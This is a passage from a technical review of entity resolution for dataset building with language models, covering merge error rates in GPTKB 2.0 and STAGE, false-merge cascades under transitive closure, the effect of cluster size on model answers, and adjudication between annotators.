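| 50 split cases | 49 | 49 | 40 |
| 50 merge cases | 50 | 50 | 46 |

They chose GPT-5 mini because it did as well as GPT-5.1 and cost much less, although 100 cases are too few to reveal a small difference between the two. GPT-5 nano, the weakest model, wrongly merged ten of the 50 new entities.

After the full run, they checked four samples of 100 cases by hand.

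| What they checked | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merges of identical names | 98 |
| Merges of different names (aliases) | 91 |
| Pairs of entities kept apart despite having the same name | 100 |
| Entities with no duplicate among the 20 most similar names | 95 |

The model made 99 correct decisions out of 100 in the model comparison, but the hand check found that 9% of the alias merges were wrong. One reason for the difference is that the hand check looked at aliases separately, and they are harder than identical names. The model comparison also measures false merges as a share of the 50 split cases, while the hand check measures them as a share of the merges the system made.

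The model comparison also left out failures of the candidate search. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini chose the right entity in all 50 merge cases, which was possible only because it was on the candidate list every time.

### What the remaining errors have in common

The published examples of errors from GPTKB 2.0 involve closely related entities. In one triple, Guidobaldo II della Rovere, an Italian duke, was influenced by Eleonora Gonzaga. The name refers to his mother, who died in 1550, but the system matched it to another Eleonora Gonzaga from the same family, who became Holy Roman Empress in the next century. In another case, the system merged GSettings, which Linux programs use to read and save their settings, with dconf, which usually stores those settings.

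In both cases, the wrong candidate fits the triple fairly well. "Influenced by" could apply to almost any member of the family, and a program that uses GSettings usually also uses dconf indirectly. A date or a more specific relation would have made the first mistake much less likely.

*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) found a similar pattern among companies. Five matching programs judged whether pairs of companies belonged to the same corporate group. They wrongly linked practically none of the randomly chosen pairs, but up to 6.5% of the unrelated pairs whose names shared a distinctive word. Candidate search removes most of the easy pairs, so the pairs left for a model to judge are mainly difficult ones.

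*STAGE* doesn't list individual errors, but it deliberately tested objects and places that are hard to tell apart. A harbour and its office, or a house and its kitchen, can be one place or two depending on the dataset's purpose. People are usually easier to count. GPTKB 2.0 also did worse on more abstract things. Its merges were correct 89% of the time for relations, such as "located in" and "is located in", and 87% of the time for classes, such as "film" and "movie".

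False merges were the more common error in both projects. This is surprising for STAGE, which keeps uncertain cases separate and so should split too often. This may be because most of its errors were confident. An "uncertain" option doesn't prevent a false merge when the model labels a house and its kitchen as the same place with high confidence.

The second checks in both systems also look only for missed merges. STAGE compares neighbouring clusters to find further merges, and GPTKB 2.0 checks each apparently new entity again for a match among the existing ones. Neither routinely has the model reconsider a merge it has already made. A builder could add such a check by showing the model all the records in a cluster and asking whether any of them describes a different entity.

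Unusually large clusters are a good place to start looking for wrong merges. In *GPTKB 2.0*, a companion paper, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) present a website where users can open a merge and see the name, the triple and the candidates the model had. They also list the entities with the most names. The United States has 128, which is plausible for a country that comes up so often. "Minister of Defence" has 77, and some of these may belong to the defence ministers of different countries.

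### How the samples shaped the figures

The STAGE study concentrated on difficult cases, such as aliases, titles and different entities with the same name. This helps find weaknesses, but the results are not estimates for a whole screenplay. Exact name matching found only about half of the true pairs of English characters in the study. It would probably do much better on ordinary records, because a screenplay prints the speaker's name above each speech. STAGE's advantage would then be smaller, and its own error rate would probably be lower too.

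Each GPTKB 2.0 sample has a different bias. Hu and colleagues get 94.5% by averaging the two merge figures, which gives identical names and aliases equal weight. If most merges join identical names, as seems likely, closer to 98% of all merges are correct.

They drew the alias sample from triples, so aliases that occur in more triples were more likely to be sampled. Common aliases such as "USA" are also among the easiest to match to the right entity, so the share of distinct aliases that point to the wrong entity may be higher than 9%.

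The perfect score for entities with the same name is the least informative of the four. The 309 law faculties alone make 47,586 pairs, more than the 41,275 shared names in the whole collection. If ten of those faculties had been entered twice by mistake, only about ten of the 47,586 pairs would be false splits, and a random sample of 100 pairs would almost certainly contain none of them. The score therefore shows that a random pair with the same name is very likely to be two different entities, but not that few entities have a duplicate.

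In *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024) note that missed matches are hard to find because the number of non-matching pairs grows with the square of the number of records. They also warn that precision on a benchmark sample is often close to 1 even when precision in the full database is much lower. A small sample contains few of the namesakes that cause false merges. If a database has 40 inventors called John Smith and the sample includes only one of them, the sample can't show any false merges involving the other 39.

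One solution is to sample entities instead of pairs. A person picks an entity and finds all of its records in the full database. Ten records make 45 pairs that should match, and if the database has a million other records, they also make ten million pairs that should not. The same work therefore reveals both false splits and false merges. Large entities may be more likely to be picked, and the calculation has to correct for this. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) gives separate formulas for samples of records, clusters and blocks of similar records.

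This method suits novels and films particularly well because someone who knows a screenplay can find all the records of one character in it. No one can do the same for a person in GPTKB 2.0, which is too large to read in full.

### Duplicates with different names

The check that found no duplicate for 95 of 100 entities covered only the 20 most similar names for each. One of the five duplicates it found was "Etiopía / Plaza de la Transparencia", a public square and transport hub in Mexico City, which was also in the collection as "Plaza Etiopía". If the sample is typical, about 80,000 of the 1.6 million entities have a duplicate that this check would find.

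Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the check would have missed duplicates with very different names. These are also the duplicates the system was most likely to create, because its candidate search compares names in the same way. The check can therefore find duplicates that just missed the search's list of five candidates, but it misses nearly all the others.

Embeddings reduce this problem for well-known names. "The Big Apple" and "New York City" share no words, yet the search put New York City on the list, presumably because the embedding model had learned to associate the two names. It can't have learned such an association for a nickname that only one family uses, or for a character in an unpublished screenplay.

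Gupta's study used public contract records in which American suppliers name their parent companies, so the true links were known even when they couldn't be inferred from the names. Heico, for example, owns Blue Aerospace. Gupta tried seven kinds of candidate search, based on words, spelling, sound, addresses and embeddings. Together, they produced 13 million pairs but missed 93.2% of the links between companies whose names had no distinctive word in common. Embeddings found only 2.9% of these links.

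These links join different companies with the same owner. They are harder to find than two names for one company, since two records of the same company often share an address. The 93.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many duplicates GPTKB 2.0 contains. But the study shows that a search can do well overall and still find almost nothing where names don't help. The embedding search found 72.5% of all the links because most of them joined companies with identical or similar names.

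A better model would not solve this, because the search would never give it the missing pairs. The search needs evidence other than names. STAGE has an advantage because it also compares descriptions, whereas GPTKB 2.0 does so only among entities with identical names. A builder could also look for records that share several facts, such as a birth date and a spouse, or ask a model to list each entity's other names and then search for those.

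The check should then use a different kind of evidence from the search. If the search compared names and descriptions, for instance, the check could look for pairs of characters who have the same relatives but never appear in the same scene.

### What to do with "uncertain"

A model that can answer "uncertain" doesn't have to guess, but the builder still has to decide what to do with the record. STAGE keeps uncertain records separate, so in the finished clusters they look the same as records the model judged to be different. GPTKB 2.0 gives an "unsure" name no entity number, so the name stays in its triple without a link. This loses a connection but avoids creating a duplicate.

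Treating uncertainty as a "no" can add many errors. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, Huang, Pei and Wang (2026) had two models match 2,000 unclear payment records to merchants. For each record, each model chose one of about 20 candidates or none. The researchers accepted a label when both models agreed and set aside the other 367 records for review.

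| Both models | Labels | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same merchant | 938 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Chose no merchant | 695 | 46 | 93.4% |

In almost all the errors, the right merchant was on the list and both models failed to pick it. A person who reviewed only the disagreements would not have seen these 46 records.

Huang and colleagues counted a choice as "no merchant" if the model's stated confidence was below 0.80. Removing this threshold corrected none of the 46 wrong "no merchant" labels, so low confidence had not caused them. Raising it to 0.86 added another 40, because more correct choices fell below it. The researchers therefore recommend separate thresholds for accepting a match and for accepting that there is none.

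The same applies to characters in a story. If a model is unsure whether the Smith on the quay is the man from the kitchen, it hasn't found evidence that they are two people. A dataset builder should store such pairs in a separate list, with the passages the model compared. Somebody can then read the pairs that matter and leave out any question whose answer depends on a pair the text doesn't settle.

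## Why does one wrong merge lead to others?

A model makes some false merges confidently, so setting aside uncertain pairs doesn't catch them. One such merge can lead to others in two ways. The program that builds the clusters may join records that the model never compared, and a cluster that contains a wrong record may change the model's later answers.

Nearly all the evidence comes from records of companies, products and people. Applying it to characters in fiction is an inference.

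### Transitive closure

A model that judges pairs of records produces a list of matches, and a program has to turn that list into clusters. The program usually applies transitive closure, so if a matches b and b matches c, all three go into one cluster. This works when both matches are correct, and the model doesn't have to compare a and c. But if one match is wrong, the program joins a and c even if the model would have rejected that pair.

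*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. Each has a record with its own address and telephone number. A third record contains only the name, so nothing in it conflicts with either restaurant. A matching program scores the third record 0.91 against the Portland record and 0.88 against the Seattle record, and closure merges the two restaurants. The program never compared the Portland and Seattle records directly, which would have revealed the different telephone numbers.

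Novels contain many records like the third one. A record that contains only "Smith" could match both the man in the kitchen and the harbour official.

Closure also requires that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but similarity doesn't guarantee this. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) illustrates the problem with a picture of a cat that turns into a dog through a series of tiny changes. Every neighbouring pair passes as a near-duplicate, but the first and last pictures show different animals.

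Mixing several kinds of link is risky for the same reason. In *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, Zheng and Xu (2026) grouped passages from government documents to keep related ones from being split between training and test data. The largest group held 1.3% of the collection when they linked passages with nearly the same text, and 1.6% when they linked passages from the same document. When they used both kinds of link together, it held 98.8%, although none of the links had to be wrong. Only two of their six collections collapsed into one large group like this, but a builder who mixes "same name" links with "same household" links should expect trouble.

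### Why a low error rate may not be enough

Suppose two characters have ten records each, which gives 100 pairs with one record from each character. If the model wrongly matches 1% of such pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false link between the two clusters is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Under transitive closure, a single false link makes all 100 pairs false matches, which raises the expected number of false matches from 1 to 63.

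Real errors are not independent, so the risk is close to 100% for characters the model often confuses and far below 63% for others.

The risk also grows with the size of the collection. Suppose every entity has ten records, and the model finds all the true matches but wrongly links one in a million pairs of records from different entities.

| Entities in the collection | False links per entity | Precision before closure | Precision after closure |
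|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 97.8% | Less than 0.01% |

The model is equally accurate in both collections, but in the larger one each entity has 20 times as many others to be confused with. Once entities average more than one false link each, chains of links start to connect a large part of the collection. At an average of two, closure puts about 80% of the entities into a single cluster.

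De Meer Pardo and Braschler (2025), in *TransClean*, found such a collapse in a test with 174,000 company records. DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to match records, had a precision of 86% on the pairs it judged, but 0.02% when they also counted the pairs implied by closure. The precision of CLER, a stronger matcher, fell only from 98% to 87%, and its recall rose from 78% to 87%, so closure slightly improved its F1. On a test of 196 records of computer monitors, DistilBERT had a precision of 36%, and closure hardly changed it.

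Pavani and colleagues at Walmart say that closure is safe when precision is above 0.9 and creates giant clusters when it is below 0.5. They had a large language model label training pairs, trained smaller models on those labels, and compared three ways of turning those models' matches into clusters. The cautious method groups each record only with its best match.

| Dataset | Records | Precision, cautious method | F1, cautious method | F1, closure | F1, verified merge |
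|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 864 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cora (citations) | 1,879 | 0.986 | 0.321 | 0.885 | 0.876 |
| Geographic settlements | 3,054 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.771 | 0.972 |
| DBLP-Scholar (citations) | 66,879 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| MusicBrainz (songs) | 193,750 | 0.509 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.277 |
| NCV | 5,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.002 | 0.667 |

The table supports the rule only loosely. Closure helped greatly on Cora, where the cautious method had split most entities. But it made the results for settlements worse despite a precision of 0.994, because it chained together different places with similar details. DBLP-Scholar lost little, although it is the only dataset with a precision below 0.5. The two datasets whose results collapsed had a precision of about 0.5 and were also the largest, which again suggests that size matters as well as precision.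 A builder should therefore measure precision after closure and read the largest clusters before relying on the 0.9 rule.

### Checking a merge before making it

Pavani and colleagues' remedy is the verified merge. The program first puts each record with its best match, as in the cautious method. It then finds pairs of clusters connected by at least one link and picks up to three typical records from each cluster. The matcher compares each selected record from one cluster with each from the other, making up to nine comparisons. A single rejection or a conflict in a decisive field, such as a telephone number, blocks the merge. When a chain connects three or more clusters, the program checks every pair so that it doesn't merge clusters by closure at this stage.

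In the Sakura example, the check adds the missing comparison between Portland and Seattle. It had the best F1, or tied for it, on four of the six datasets. But one mistaken rejection is enough to keep two halves of an entity apart. If the matcher wrongly rejects 5% of true pairs and its errors are independent, a check that needs nine comparisons will block a correct merge 37% of the time. On MusicBrainz, the verified merge was much better than closure but much worse than making no further merges, because the matcher made too many errors to be a reliable check on its own matches.

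A builder can also require more evidence for records with little in them. Pavani and colleagues set a higher threshold for pairs with few fields in common. On MusicBrainz, this raised cluster purity from 78% to 86%, where purity measures how far each cluster contains a single entity. For characters, merging a bare "Smith" would take stronger evidence than merging "Harbourmaster Smith".

Other methods also consider the surrounding links, which can outweigh a false one. Label propagation repeatedly assigns each record to the cluster with the most support among its neighbours, so a single link between two groups of ten well-connected records has little effect. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven clustering methods on records of people, using ordinary matching scores without a language model. The best methods reduced errors by up to 66% compared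 with closure. On the dataset with that result, false splits fell by 88% and false merges by only 16%. Closure needs a strict threshold to keep out false links, and that threshold also discards weak but correct links that the other methods can keep.

*Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (Wang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) combines label propagation with a language model, which it queries only about records whose neighbours don't determine the label. With the same spending limit, this method outscored three other methods based on language models on all eight test datasets. Voting by neighbours probably protects small clusters less well, because a character with two records has hardly any neighbours to outvote a false link.

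Rerunning the matcher on the pairs that closure implied can also reveal false merges. In De Meer Pardo and Braschler's test, CLER accepted 213,000 pairs of company records, and these implied another 69,000. CLER rejected 48,500 of the implied pairs, which was a clear sign of false merges and required no human labels. Their method uses such rejections to find suspicious clusters, then looks for the few links that hold each one together. With 10,000 correct labels to check those links, the method removed 78% of CLER's false matches and only 2% of the true ones. With DistilBERT, a weaker matcher, it removed 96% of the false matches but also 36% of the true ones.

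A rejected pair doesn't always mean there was a false merge. *Ground Truth Inference for Weakly Supervised Entity Matching* (2022) looked for similar contradictions in the answer keys of matching benchmarks. Wrong matches caused 40% of them. The other 60% came from missing matches, which closure would have repaired.

### How a larger cluster changes the model's answers

Many systems build clusters gradually. When a new record arrives, a language model receives the records already in a cluster and decides whether the new one belongs there. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the decision depends on how many records the model receives.

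The study used records of French companies that had won public contracts. It included all 266 companies with at least 17 records. Each record gave a company's name, city and postcode. Official registration numbers, which the models did not see, showed which records belonged together, so nobody had to judge the matches.

For each company, the researchers chose three new records, one from that company and two from other companies with similar names. They showed each new record to the model together with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 verified records of the company and asked for a yes or no. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so only the number of verified records changed.

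| Model | False matches, 1 record | False matches, 16 records | True matches found, 1 record | True matches found, 16 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1% | 37.6% | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.4% | 33.8% | 42.5% | 81.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 4.1% | 17.7% | 14.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.4% | 24.1% | 2.6% | 62.4% |
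| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% | 22.0% | 0% | 53% |

False matches rose by 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points in the six open models, and by 24.0 and 22.0 points in the two Claude models, which the researchers tested on 100 of the companies. False matches still rose when Sonnet 5 was allowed to reason before answering.

The models also found many more true matches, so the extra records might simply have helped them. To check, Han and colleagues measured the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random true record a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the open models, the AUC rose from about 0.7 by only 0.05 to 0.08. The extra records made the models slightly better at telling companies apart, but mostly made them more likely to answer yes.

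When the researchers raised the threshold so that false matches were no more common with 16 records than with one, Qwen2.5-7B found 15% of the true matches with 16 records, compared with 23% with one. Only Qwen3-32B clearly gained from the extra records.

Han and colleagues attribute this to shared features counting for more than differences. Each record added to a cluster brings another city, legal form or word that a new record may share, while the features that set the new record apart stay the same.

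### What the controls ruled out

Longer prompts did not cause the effect. Repeating one record 16 times made the prompt just as long, but false matches became rarer in five of the six open models and rose by only about one point in the other. Showing the 16 records in reverse order changed the rate by less than a point, and adding street addresses made no real difference. The rise in false matches appeared in 16 of 18 combinations of open models with reworded prompts.

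Sixteen records also give the model 16 chances to find one that resembles the new record. To test whether this explained the false matches, the researchers asked about each verified record separately and counted a match if any comparison produced a yes. The extra chances accounted for the false matches with 16 records in three of the open models, but not in the other three. One of those, Mistral-24B, accepted 24% of the false records when it saw all 16 verified records together but only 7% when it compared them separately, so seeing the whole cluster had led to matches that no single comparison produced.

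### One planted false merge

Han and colleagues then tested whether one false merge leads to another. They took clusters of four verified records and replaced one record with an intruder from another company. The model then judged a second record from the intruder's company.

Qwen2.5-32B accepted the second record 31% of the time when the cluster was clean and 55% of the time when it contained the intruder. The rate rose in all six open models, in Haiku 5.5 (from 7.5% to 14.2%), and in Sonnet 5 with reasoning (from 13.2% to 24.5%). The rise for Sonnet 5 without reasoning was too small to be conclusive.

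These later errors are partly reasonable. The prompt described all the records as verified, and if the intruder did belong to the cluster, the other records from its company would belong there too. A more capable model might therefore be more likely to make these later errors, unless the prompt allows it to question the cluster.

### Where the effect disappears

Han and colleagues repeated the study with 102 companies from Czech and Bulgarian contract notices. Showing the models more records did not significantly raise the false match rate for any of the six open models. A single record, which included a full address, was enough to find 77% to 99% of the true matches, compared with 3% to 42% in France. Extra records seem to raise the false match rate when one record is weak evidence of identity, which is also when a dataset builder has most reason to show the model several.

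With the Czech and Bulgarian records, the planted merge still raised Qwen2.5-32B's acceptance of the intruder's second record from 2% to 68%. Good records can keep a cluster's size from affecting the answers, but an existing false merge can still lead to others.

### Setting a stricter threshold

The researchers also had the open models cluster 2,572 records with confusingly similar names. Every model had a higher F1 when shown the whole cluster than when shown only its first record. But with the whole cluster, Qwen2.5-14B's precision fell from 0.74 to 0.61, so a dataset builder who looked only at F1 would choose this option and miss the extra false merges.

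The most effective remedy was to require a probability higher than 0.5 before counting an answer as a yes. Han and colleagues used labelled records to find a threshold at which models were as precise when shown the whole cluster as when shown one record. On other records, five of the six models then found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true pairs with the whole cluster as with one record. They showed no detectable loss of precision, though the test was too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

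One threshold for all clusters worked as well as a separate one for each cluster size. Later checks, in which the model compared each member with the cluster's first record and removed those it rejected, cost more and did not improve the result. Neither asking the model to look for evidence of a different company nor showing it only the latest four records removed the effect.

Setting a threshold requires access to the model's probabilities, which the researchers could not get from the Claude models. Even when the probabilities are available, they may be too extreme to separate right answers from wrong ones. In clusters of eight or more records, Qwen2.5-32B gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.9999 in 90% of its decisions, including 83% of the wrong ones. In that case, a builder has to use the raw scores from which the model computes the probabilities.

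### Why grouping many records at once has the opposite effect

In Fu and colleagues' method, called in-context clustering, the model divides a whole set of records into groups, and a program then combines groups from different sets in further rounds. Han and colleagues tried this kind of prompt with their French companies, adding two unrelated records to each set. As the sets grew, false matches became rarer or stayed about the same, with changes between −39.5 and +0.1 points. The models also found fewer true matches, because they more often left the new record outside the company's group.

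The form of the question probably explains much of this. A model asked yes or no whether a record belongs in a finished cluster may say yes because of one shared feature. If it instead groups all the records together, there is no finished cluster to join, and it can leave a weakly fitting record on its own.

Large, uneven sets may also have contributed to the false splits. Fu and colleagues got the best results with nine records from four entities, in roughly equal numbers, and accuracy dropped when sets were larger than nine or ten. Han and colleagues' largest sets had 19 records, at least 16 of them from one company. Their test also left out a safeguard in the original method that checks for records that resemble another group more than their own and then asks the model again. False splits may therefore be less common when a builder follows Fu and colleagues' advice.

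### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Error it favours | Main way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions followed by closure | False merges, especially in large collections | Compare several records before each merge |
| Comparison with one representative record | False splits | Choose a detailed and typical record |
| Comparison with the whole cluster | False merges, increasingly as the cluster grows | Set a stricter threshold on labelled records |
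| Joint grouping | False splits in large sets | Keep sets to about nine records, evenly divided |

Using one representative greatly limits how many wrong pairs a single wrong answer can cause. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, derive a formula that applies to the two characters with ten records each. The model compares each of the second character's records with the first character's representative, so a 1% false match rate produces 0.1 false matches on average. Each false match misplaces one record, which creates ten false pairs and loses nine true ones. The expected total is 1.9 wrong pairs, compared with 63 when the model judges every pair and closure is then applied.

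This design can miss a true match that doesn't resemble the representative. In Gui and Shen's simulation of 100 records of one entity, the model wrongly answered "different" 10% of the time. Using a representative left 17% of the pairs in separate clusters, far fewer than the 46% separated by asking about pairs in random order and treating every answer as final.

Some designs mix these features, such as the format in *Match, Compare, or Select?* (2024) in which the model chooses the best match from several candidates. When Han and colleagues used this format with whole clusters as the candidates, false matches rose by 22 to 43 points as the true company's cluster grew, so offering alternatives did not remove the effect. Wang and colleagues found that joint grouping scored higher than both candidate selection and pairwise questions on all eight of their datasets. However, their scores combine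 false merges with false splits, so a builder who worries more about one kind of error can't use them to choose a design.

### Does this apply to characters in fiction?

Merging records about characters will probably cause similar problems. A description such as "the doctor", like the French companies' names, is weak evidence that two records refer to the same character. A main character can have hundreds of records, which mention so many places, relatives and actions that almost any namesake will share something with them. If a minor character's record is mistakenly added to that cluster, the minor character's other records may follow, and an overall score will hardly change.

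STAGE's last merging step shows the model whole clusters, with all their names and timelines, so it could be vulnerable to this effect. Its published errors don't show whether that happened. BookCoref reduces the risk by removing doubtful links before it extends the clusters.

But long chains of false links are less likely in a novel than in a national company register, because a novel has far fewer entities. The plot can also rule out a match, as when one Smith telephones another.

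Applying a decision throughout a text can even be useful. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (2025) describes a system for French fiction that applies its decisions about names to the whole document. This raised the B-cubed score by 5 to 10 points in texts of more than 20,000 tokens. B-cubed gives most weight to frequently mentioned characters, so the gain doesn't rule out harm to minor ones.

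A builder could answer this question for a particular model by repeating Han and colleagues' test with a novel. The model would judge the same namesake's record alongside 1, 4 and then 16 verified records of the main character. If it accepts the namesake more often as the number of verified records grows, the builder should not give it whole clusters without setting a stricter threshold.

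## Does a model resolve disagreements between annotators well?

A builder can guard against one model's false merges by having several annotators label the same text. When their labels conflict, the builder has to take a vote or ask an adjudicator to decide.

When the labels are groups, voting on each pair can merge mentions that most annotators kept apart. Suppose one annotator puts all three Smiths in one cluster, a second merges only the quay Smith and the kitchen Smith, and a third merges only the quay Smith and the telephone Smith. The quay Smith then matches each of the others by two votes to one. Transitive closure puts all three in one cluster, although two of the three annotators kept the kitchen Smith and the telephone Smith apart. An adjudicator who reads the passage can choose a complete grouping instead.

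### Voting against adjudication

Negi and colleagues studied opinion labels, which, like clusters, have parts that must fit together. From the review "moules were excellent, lobster ravioli was very salty", an annotator should extract the triples (moules, excellent, positive) and (lobster ravioli, salty, negative). A harder version of the task uses quadruples, which add a category such as food quality, and some targets and opinions are only implied. There are 12 categories for restaurants and 112 for laptops.

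The researchers compared their adjudicator, which was also the best of the three annotating models, with three voting rules. Each rule required support from two of the three annotators:

- Exact voting keeps an opinion only if two annotators gave it in identical form.
- Flexible voting also groups opinions that have the same sentiment and overlapping words, then keeps the most common version.
- Element-wise voting matches up similar opinions and takes a majority on each part, so the result can combine parts from different annotators.

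The table gives F1 scores against human labels for the largest models tested, which had roughly 30 billion parameters. An opinion counts as correct only if every part matches.

| Test data | Best single annotator | Exact vote | Flexible vote | Element-wise vote | Model adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples, laptops | 45.7 | 47.8 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 46.8 |
| Triples, restaurants 2014 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
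| Triples, restaurants 2015 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Triples, restaurants 2016 | 65.4 | 64.6 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| Quadruples, laptops | 15.8 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 19.0 |
| Quadruples, restaurants | 28.4 | 27.3 | 23.8 | 27.3 | 40.5 |

On triples, exact voting and the adjudicator did about equally well, both averaging 61.4. On quadruples, the adjudicator was clearly better, and every voting rule scored below the best single annotator. Exact voting discarded too much. For restaurants, its recall was 19%, compared with 40% for the adjudicator, and its precision was 46%, compared with 41%.

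A weak adjudicator can make the labels worse. In the middle size class, a 14-billion-parameter adjudicator that did not reason at length before answering had lower triple scores than the best annotator on all four datasets. When Negi and colleagues gave the same annotations to a four-billion-parameter model that did reason at length, the score on the 2014 restaurant reviews rose from 61.7 to 66.5, slightly above exact voting. They suggest that reasoning may matter more than size here.

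Even the best quadruple scores are low. A program trained on human labels scored 42.6 for laptops and 60.6 for restaurants. Current models are much larger than those in this study and would probably do better, but the comparison between methods is still useful. Adjudication helped most when the labels had many connected parts, as clusters do.

### Corrections and inventions

The voting rules can use only what the annotators proposed, but the adjudicator rereads the review and can add something new. Negi and colleagues counted how often it did.

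| Adjudicator's output | Triples | Matching the human labels | Quadruples | Matching the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied whole from an annotator | 2,643 | 62% | 1,133 | 40% |
| Recombined from annotators' parts | 17 | 12% | 291 | 17% |
| Contains something new | 98 | 9% | 711 | 12% |

A third of the quadruples (711) contained something no annotator had proposed, and only 84 of these were correct. Deleting all 711 would have removed those 84 but raised precision from 27% to 35% and slightly improved F1.

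But many of the other 627 may have been partial corrections. A quadruple whose category was corrected still counts as wrong if any other part differs from the human label. For restaurants, the F1 for the category alone rose from 55 for the best annotator to 72 for the adjudicator, while the F1 for the opinion's wording hardly changed, so the adjudicator was probably correcting categories in quadruples that had another mistake.

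One laptop review praised a computer and its battery life. The annotators proposed several categories for the computer, all wrong. The adjudicator chose "laptop, operation performance", which no annotator had proposed and which matched the human label. For the battery, two annotators chose the same wrong category and the third chose the right one. The adjudicator agreed with the third, while a majority vote would have selected the wrong category.

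Another review began "It arrived so fast". The guidelines for triples allow only targets that appear in the text, but one annotator gave the target as "delivery" and another as "arrival". The adjudicator kept "delivery", which is a sensible reading but breaks the rule. Because the adjudicator had copied this target from an annotator, restricting it to copying annotators' answers would not keep out every invented target.

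New content from the adjudicator is a correction if the source text supports it and the guidelines allow it. A program can check, for example, whether quoted words occur in the text or whether each mention appears in exactly one cluster, but not whether two mentions of "Smith" refer to the same man. Dataset builders should ask the adjudicator for the supporting passage whenever it proposes a merge that no annotator made, and have a person read those cases first.

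Forbidding new labels would also cause errors. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, a person settled conflicts between GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without knowing which model had given which label. The person chose GPT-5-mini's label in about 49% of conflicts, Claude's in 41%, and a third label in roughly 10%, where both models were wrong.

The human labels used for scoring may be wrong too. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) examined 46 cases in which GPT-4o and o3-mini disagreed with human annotators. In many of them the annotators were wrong, and in a few both the annotators and the models were wrong.

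### Disagreements about where one entity ends

Some disagreements are about conventions. *Who Argues What?* (La Cava, Monea and Greco, 2026) labelled 39,281 people, places, laws and other entities in 44 American election debates. Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated each speaking turn three times, and a label entered the dataset if at least two runs gave the same type to the same words.

Gemini consistently marked more entities than GPT-5.5. It occasionally split a single entity incorrectly, such as the court case "Roe v. Wade". "Vice President Biden" caused a similar problem because it can be read as one person or as a role followed by a person. The human experts also found such cases ambiguous.

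La Cava and colleagues resolved these differences through the vote among runs and a human check. The vote removes a split that Gemini makes in only one run, but keeps one that it makes in every run. For the human check, three experts labelled 105 turns without seeing Gemini's labels. Their kappa was 0.919, and adding Gemini's final labels as a fourth annotator lowered it only to 0.900. This implies a kappa of roughly 0.88 between Gemini and a typical expert, which is very good agreement.

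However, the 105 turns are only about 1% of the corpus. The check is good evidence about the labels as a whole, but it could not repair false splits in the other turns. A written rule is more useful for this kind of conflict. Gemini's prompt already had a rule to include titles in people's names, with "President Biden" as an example, so a program could search for titles next to names and correct the labels that break the rule.

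### When a model nearly matches human agreement

In *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026) describe judgeWEL, a dataset of names in Luxembourgish. They labelled sentences automatically, mainly by following Wikipedia links, and needed a model to discard the badly labelled ones. Two native speakers judged 500 sentences, agreed on 414 (kappa 0.66), and reached a consensus on the other 86. The researchers then compared several models' verdicts with the humans' final verdicts.

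GPT-5 matched 405 of the 500 consensus verdicts, with a kappa of 0.62. The two people agreed with each other on 414 sentences, but GPT-5's score should be compared with how often each of them matched the consensus. Because each verdict was either "keep" or "discard", the consensus on each of the 86 disputed sentences matched one of the two people. Each person therefore matched the consensus on an average of 414 + 43 = 457 sentences, 52 more than GPT-5. The people had an advantage because they had helped to make the consensus, so a fair comparison would need a third person who had not taken part.

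The other models did worse. GPT-OSS-120B matched 367 verdicts and Gemma 3 27B matched 177. Discarding every sentence would have matched 318. Their errors were often one-sided. Gemma discarded all 60 of the correctly labelled sentences that contained no names. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B both discarded every approved sentence that contained a name in the "miscellaneous" category, so a vote between them would not have kept any of those sentences.

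GPT-5 and its cheaper version, GPT-5-mini, gave identical verdicts on the whole set. A panel that included both would have counted one opinion twice.

### Why a majority of models is weaker evidence

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 90% of the time. This is the reason for taking a vote, and it fails if the judges tend to be wrong about the same items. The effective number of judges is an estimate of how many independent ones would provide as much information:

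effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number of judges is n when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1, because all the judges then make the same mistakes.

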